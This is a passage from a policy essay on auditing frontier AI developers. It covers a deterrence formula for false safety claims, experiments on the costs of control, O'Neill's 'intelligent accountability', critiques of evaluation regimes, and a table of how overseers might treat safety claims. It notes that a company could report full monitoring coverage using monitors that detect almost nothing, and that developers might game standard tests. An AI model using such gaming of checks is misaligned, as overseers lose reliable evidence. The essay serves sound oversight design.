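Suppose a developer gains 30 units from making a false claim and loses 90 if caught, and an audit detects a false claim half the time. The auditor must then check at least two thirds of claims to ensure that lying brings no net gain. If audits detect less than a third of the false claims they examine, even auditing every claim is not enough to remove the incentive to lie. The developer must also be unable to predict which claims the auditor will pick, or it can lie about the others.

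Since the condition multiplies q, h and V, the product is small if any one of them is near zero, even when the other two are high. Before the grade cards, Los Angeles restaurants faced inspections but lost little from a low score. OpenAI had a valuable reputation at stake when it pledged computing power for alignment research, but outsiders could not see that it was providing less than it had promised.

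Other ways of discovering a lie reduce the auditing needed. If there is a 20% chance that an employee or customer exposes the lie independently of the audit, q can fall from two thirds to one third. False alarms have the opposite effect, because they punish honest developers too. If auditors wrongly accuse 5% of honest developers and everyone believes them, q has to rise to about 74%.

A legal penalty of F changes the condition to qh(V + F) ≥ g. A regulator could also require the audit before release and block any model that fails. The developer would then lose the gain from the lie as well as its reputation, so the condition would be qh(V + g) ≥ g. The table shows how often an auditor would have to check to deter a lie worth 30.

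| What the developer loses if the audit exposes the lie | Hit rate 20% | Hit rate 50% | Hit rate 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation worth 90 | Never enough | 67% | 37% |
| Reputation worth 90, plus a fine of 60 | 100% | 40% | 22% |
| Reputation worth 90, plus the gain from the lie | Never enough | 50% | 28% |
| Reputation worth 10 | Never enough | Never enough | Never enough |
| Reputation worth 10, plus a fine of 60 | Never enough | 86% | 48% |
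| Reputation worth 10, plus the gain from the lie | Never enough | Never enough | 83% |

Law makes the most difference to a developer whose reputation is worth only 10 units, perhaps because it thinks the race is nearly over. Without a fine or the power to block a release, no audit would deter it. But the fine has to be large. If each unit in the table is $1 billion, the $1 million maximum under California's SB 53 would lower the required q by less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

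Based on the first row, an overseer might audit a company less often because it has a lot to lose. That is reasonable while the company's reputation remains valuable to it, but outsiders can't easily tell when its managers no longer expect to need that reputation.

All of this concerns deliberate lies. Anthropic apparently did not know that its contractors' bioweapon filters were off, so a larger penalty for lying would not have fixed the problem, but an audit could have by finding it.

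### Whether people behave worse when someone checks them

Auditing may also make people feel distrusted and stop doing more than they have to, an effect the formula leaves out. Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested this with a two-player game. An agent had 120 points and could give any number to a principal, who received double. The principal could either require a minimum gift or leave the choice entirely to the agent. Each agent decided in advance how much to give in each case.

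| Minimum the principal could require | Average gift when the principal required it | Average gift when the principal left the agent free |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.2 | 25.1 |
| 10 | 17.5 | 23.0 |
| 20 | 25.4 | 26.7 |

A minimum of 5 halved the average gift. A minimum of 20 lowered it only slightly, because the least generous agents had to give much more, which nearly made up for the others giving less. Most of the agents who reacted badly said they took the requirement as a sign of distrust. Agents reacted less badly when the experimenters, rather than the principal, imposed the minimum.

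Later experiments found smaller negative effects of control. *Hidden costs of control* (Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner, 2011) repeated the low and medium versions four times with 476 participants. Some agents again gave less when the principal controlled them, but usually not enough to cancel the benefit of control. Among another 228 people, whose pay did not depend on their choices, the negative effects outweighed the benefits. People may therefore resent control more in a hypothetical case than when acting on that resentment costs them money. Outside the laboratory, *Is There a Hidden Cost of Control in Naturally Occurring Markets?* by Landry, Lange and colleagues found little sign of such effects in data from nearly 3,000 households.

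Evidence from workplaces is more worrying for AI. Herz and Zihlmann (2024), in *Adverse effects of control?*, paid online workers a dollar to extract information from 20 pictures of lacrosse matches. Workers could skip a picture by calling it unreadable. In a second round, the researchers told a random half of the workers that they would lose their pay if they skipped more than eight. Those workers got 5.5% fewer pictures right than they otherwise would have. The drop was 20.5% on the hardest third of the pictures, and there was no significant change on the easiest third. Almost all of the decline came from workers who had spent more time on the task when nobody was checking.

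Herz and Zihlmann deliberately chose a control that was easy to evade, since a lazy worker could type nonsense instead of skipping. Their experiment therefore measured the harm checking can do but almost none of the benefit. They cite other field studies in which monitoring reduced employee theft and made people work harder at simple jobs. Belot and Schröder studied a job with several parts and found that monitoring improved the part the employer watched and worsened the rest.

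A better-designed check may avoid much of the harm. In *Is This Really Kneaded?*, Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2025) worked with a German bakery chain that removed two unpopular checklists from a random half of its shops. Sales rose, fewer shop managers left, and measurable problems did not increase. The gains came entirely from shops where regional managers had predicted that the change would help. Afterwards, the whole chain dropped a checklist that staff found demeaning but kept another that helped to coordinate production.

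These results do not apply directly to a company like Google or OpenAI. A corporation has no feelings to hurt, and competition gives it a strong reason to keep working whether or not a regulator trusts it. If the law requires an audit of every frontier developer, no company has much reason to take the audit as a personal accusation. Anthropic and OpenAI also volunteered to admit embedded evaluators, which suggests they do not see outside scrutiny mainly as an insult.

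But people inside the company can resent being checked. Safety research is difficult, and many of the people who do it care about the result, so they resemble the workers whose performance fell most in the lacrosse experiment. An audit that made them fill in forms to prove they were not cheating could lose more in effort than it gained in honesty. An audit in which reviewers reread their results and asked good questions probably would not. METR's questions led Anthropic to correct its account of how it trained its models. A researcher who wants the work to be right might welcome that kind of check.

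### What people do when an audit counts things

O'Neill's complaint about audit is less about resentment than about how it changes professionals' work. She argues that Britain's public services adopted performance indicators because they were easy to measure and control. A hospital that must cut its waiting list has a reason to favour quick operations, even if other patients need treatment more. A school that needs high marks has a reason to choose the easier exam. Professionals also spend time recording their work that they could have spent with patients or pupils.

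In the 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill separates two jobs an audit can do. It can give the institution a reason to behave well, and it can give outsiders evidence about whether to trust it. An audit might do the first but not the second if its findings are too technical for outsiders to use. School league tables have the opposite fault. They are easy to read, but only because they treat marks in very different subjects as equivalent.

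Part of her evidence is weak. She notes that the British public reported less trust in institutions over the same decades that accountability grew, and suspects that accountability was the wrong remedy. Scandals or more aggressive newspapers could also explain the decline. She herself argues in the 2002 lectures that polls are poor evidence of whom people trust, since many who say they distrust doctors still want operations.

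Her point about indicators doesn't depend on the polls, and it applies to AI developers at least as well as to hospitals. A nurse under pressure to meet a target still has professional standards that counter that pressure. A developer racing its rivals has commercial reasons to do whatever passes the check and little more. An auditor can easily measure the share of conversations that a company's monitors cover, for instance, but a company that wanted a good score could reach 100% with a monitor that detects almost nothing.

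O'Neill's worry that checking can weaken professional judgement applies mostly to a developer's safety staff. A company that must pass 200 standard tests may tell its best researchers to work on those tests instead of an odd result that they think is more dangerous. This would matter less in an industry that already knew which failures to look for, but in AI, many of the useful discoveries so far have come from researchers following up unexpected results.

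Her alternative is "intelligent accountability", in which institutions give an account of their work to independent people who have enough time and experience to judge it. She doesn't think a standard set of indicators can replace that judgement. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that AI auditors choose their own criteria, change the scope of an audit when something unexpected comes up, and protect their tests from gaming.

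METR's reviews of Anthropic come fairly close to this. But judgement is harder to repeat than a measurement, so it requires more trust in whoever exercises it. Replacing a checklist with an expert's opinion makes a check harder to game, but easier for a friendly expert to skew. A sensible compromise would be to use simple counts for things like monitoring coverage and expert judgement for whether the monitors work.

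### Whether evaluations give developers credibility they haven't earned

O'Neill also says that audit is not worth having if it encourages trust in the untrustworthy. The case of Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, shows how this can happen. He got away with it for almost two decades, as *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017) notes. American regulators examined his business several times in that time but never confirmed his supposed trades with an independent party. Their inspector general later found that Madoff had used the examinations to reassure hesitant investors. Those investors might have been safer if the regulators had never examined him.

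*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a post by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, similarly accuses AI evaluators of helping developers with their public relations while having no power to stop them. The author knew of no outside evaluation that had ever blocked or delayed a model. The post also claims that evaluators attract money and talent that could have gone into campaigning for binding laws, and that they consistently avoid mentioning extinction. Insiders told the author that they can't publicly oppose AI companies without losing access to the companies' models.

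The post's other main objection is about the burden of proof. Leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, and they disagree about nearly everything else. The author therefore thinks developers should have to prove that their work won't kill everyone before they continue. Evaluators instead look for evidence that a particular model is dangerous, so in practice the developer can continue unless the evaluators find it.

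Evaluators and their defenders reply that voluntary evaluation can help bring about regulation, because lawmakers find it easier to require a test that already exists. METR, for example, gives technical help to the European Union's AI Office. It also says that its reports on companies disclose any conflicts of interest it can't remove. Brundage and colleagues, who include staff from METR and another evaluator, Apollo Research, warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". To prevent this, they propose standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers.

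Defenders also point out that some binding laws now exist, including SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, but this only partly answers the objection. SB 53 makes a developer follow its own published framework, but it does not require an outside audit or give anyone outside the company the power to reject a model. OpenAI did shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, but only after its own tests.

The critics are right that people may use a favourable finding to give a developer credibility. A headline saying that METR agrees the risk is low will reach many more readers than METR's reasons for doubting Anthropic's methods. But the same reviews gave critics some of their best evidence, including that Anthropic's monitoring looked weaker than the public version of its report suggested. Without the reviews, criticism of the company's "low" rating would have been less informed. Whether evaluation helps the developer or its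 critics more depends on whether the evaluator can publish unfavourable findings and whether it states how much its check could have missed.

The test does not determine the burden of proof. In the earlier example, passing a check with a 50% hit rate lowered a model's chance of a serious flaw from 10% to 5.3%. The developer could then release the model under a rule that allows release unless someone finds a flaw, but not under one that forbids release until the chance is below 1%.

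American drug regulation changed in this way. Under a 1938 law, a company could normally sell a new drug after 60 days if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object. Since 1962, the company has had to wait for the FDA's approval and show that the drug is both safe and effective. Companies needed test results under both laws, but after 1962 weak results counted against them. AI evaluators could likewise work under either rule. While the rule is still unsettled, governments may get used to treating "no evidence of danger" as permission. Evaluators would help by saying plainly when their results are too weak to show that a model is safe.

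### What an overseer could do with each kind of claim

An overseer, such as a regulator or a hospital's board, usually has to act before anyone settles these arguments. It can accept a developer's claim and act as if it were true, or refuse the claim and plan as if the developer had never made it. Refusing a claim is different from deciding that it is false.

An overseer can also accept a claim with conditions. Some conditions improve the evidence, such as requiring an outside audit. Others reduce the damage if the claim is wrong. Suppose a hospital would lose 1,000 times as much from a disaster as it gains from using a model. By Coleman's rule, it needs to be 99.9% confident in the model. If barring the model from changing prescriptions cuts the possible loss to 50 times the gain, 98% is enough. Conditions that limit damage are especially useful when nobody knows a test's hit rate.

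The table applies this to the evidence available in December 2026. Its last column is for cases where a false claim could do serious harm. When the stakes are low and the decision is reversible, an overseer could reasonably accept more.

| Safety claim | What reputation adds now | What commitment adds now | What verification adds now | What is left to trust | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
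| What a model can do or tends to do | Little, since a record with weaker models says little about stronger ones | A promise to publish tests, including bad results | Proof that a model can do something; weak evidence that it can't or won't | That the testers tried hard enough, and that the model acts the same outside tests | Accept with conditions, such as outside tests and limits on the model's access; refuse any claim that it would never cause a catastrophe |
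| Whether safeguards work | A good deal where customers can see failures; little where they can't | Contracts, and laws against deceiving customers | Strong evidence if the auditor can attack the safeguards and also read complete logs | Accounts, dates and attacks that the audit did not cover | Accept for what a recent audit covered; otherwise accept with conditions |
| What the company does internally | Little, unless insiders talk or the company admits failures | A published framework, which SB 53 makes large developers follow | Good evidence where the practice leaves records and the auditor chooses which to see | Anything nobody recorded, and anything staff are afraid to mention | Accept with conditions, such as private interviews and an expiry date; refuse if no outsider has had access |
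| What the company will do | Some support for cheap promises, such as publishing reports; little for a costly pause | The main support, if breaking the promise is expensive and the company can't rewrite it | Evidence about past promises and about whether the company is able to keep new ones | Whether it will still want to keep the promise when a rival is ahead | Accept routine promises; refuse to rely on a promise to pause unless someone else can enforce it |
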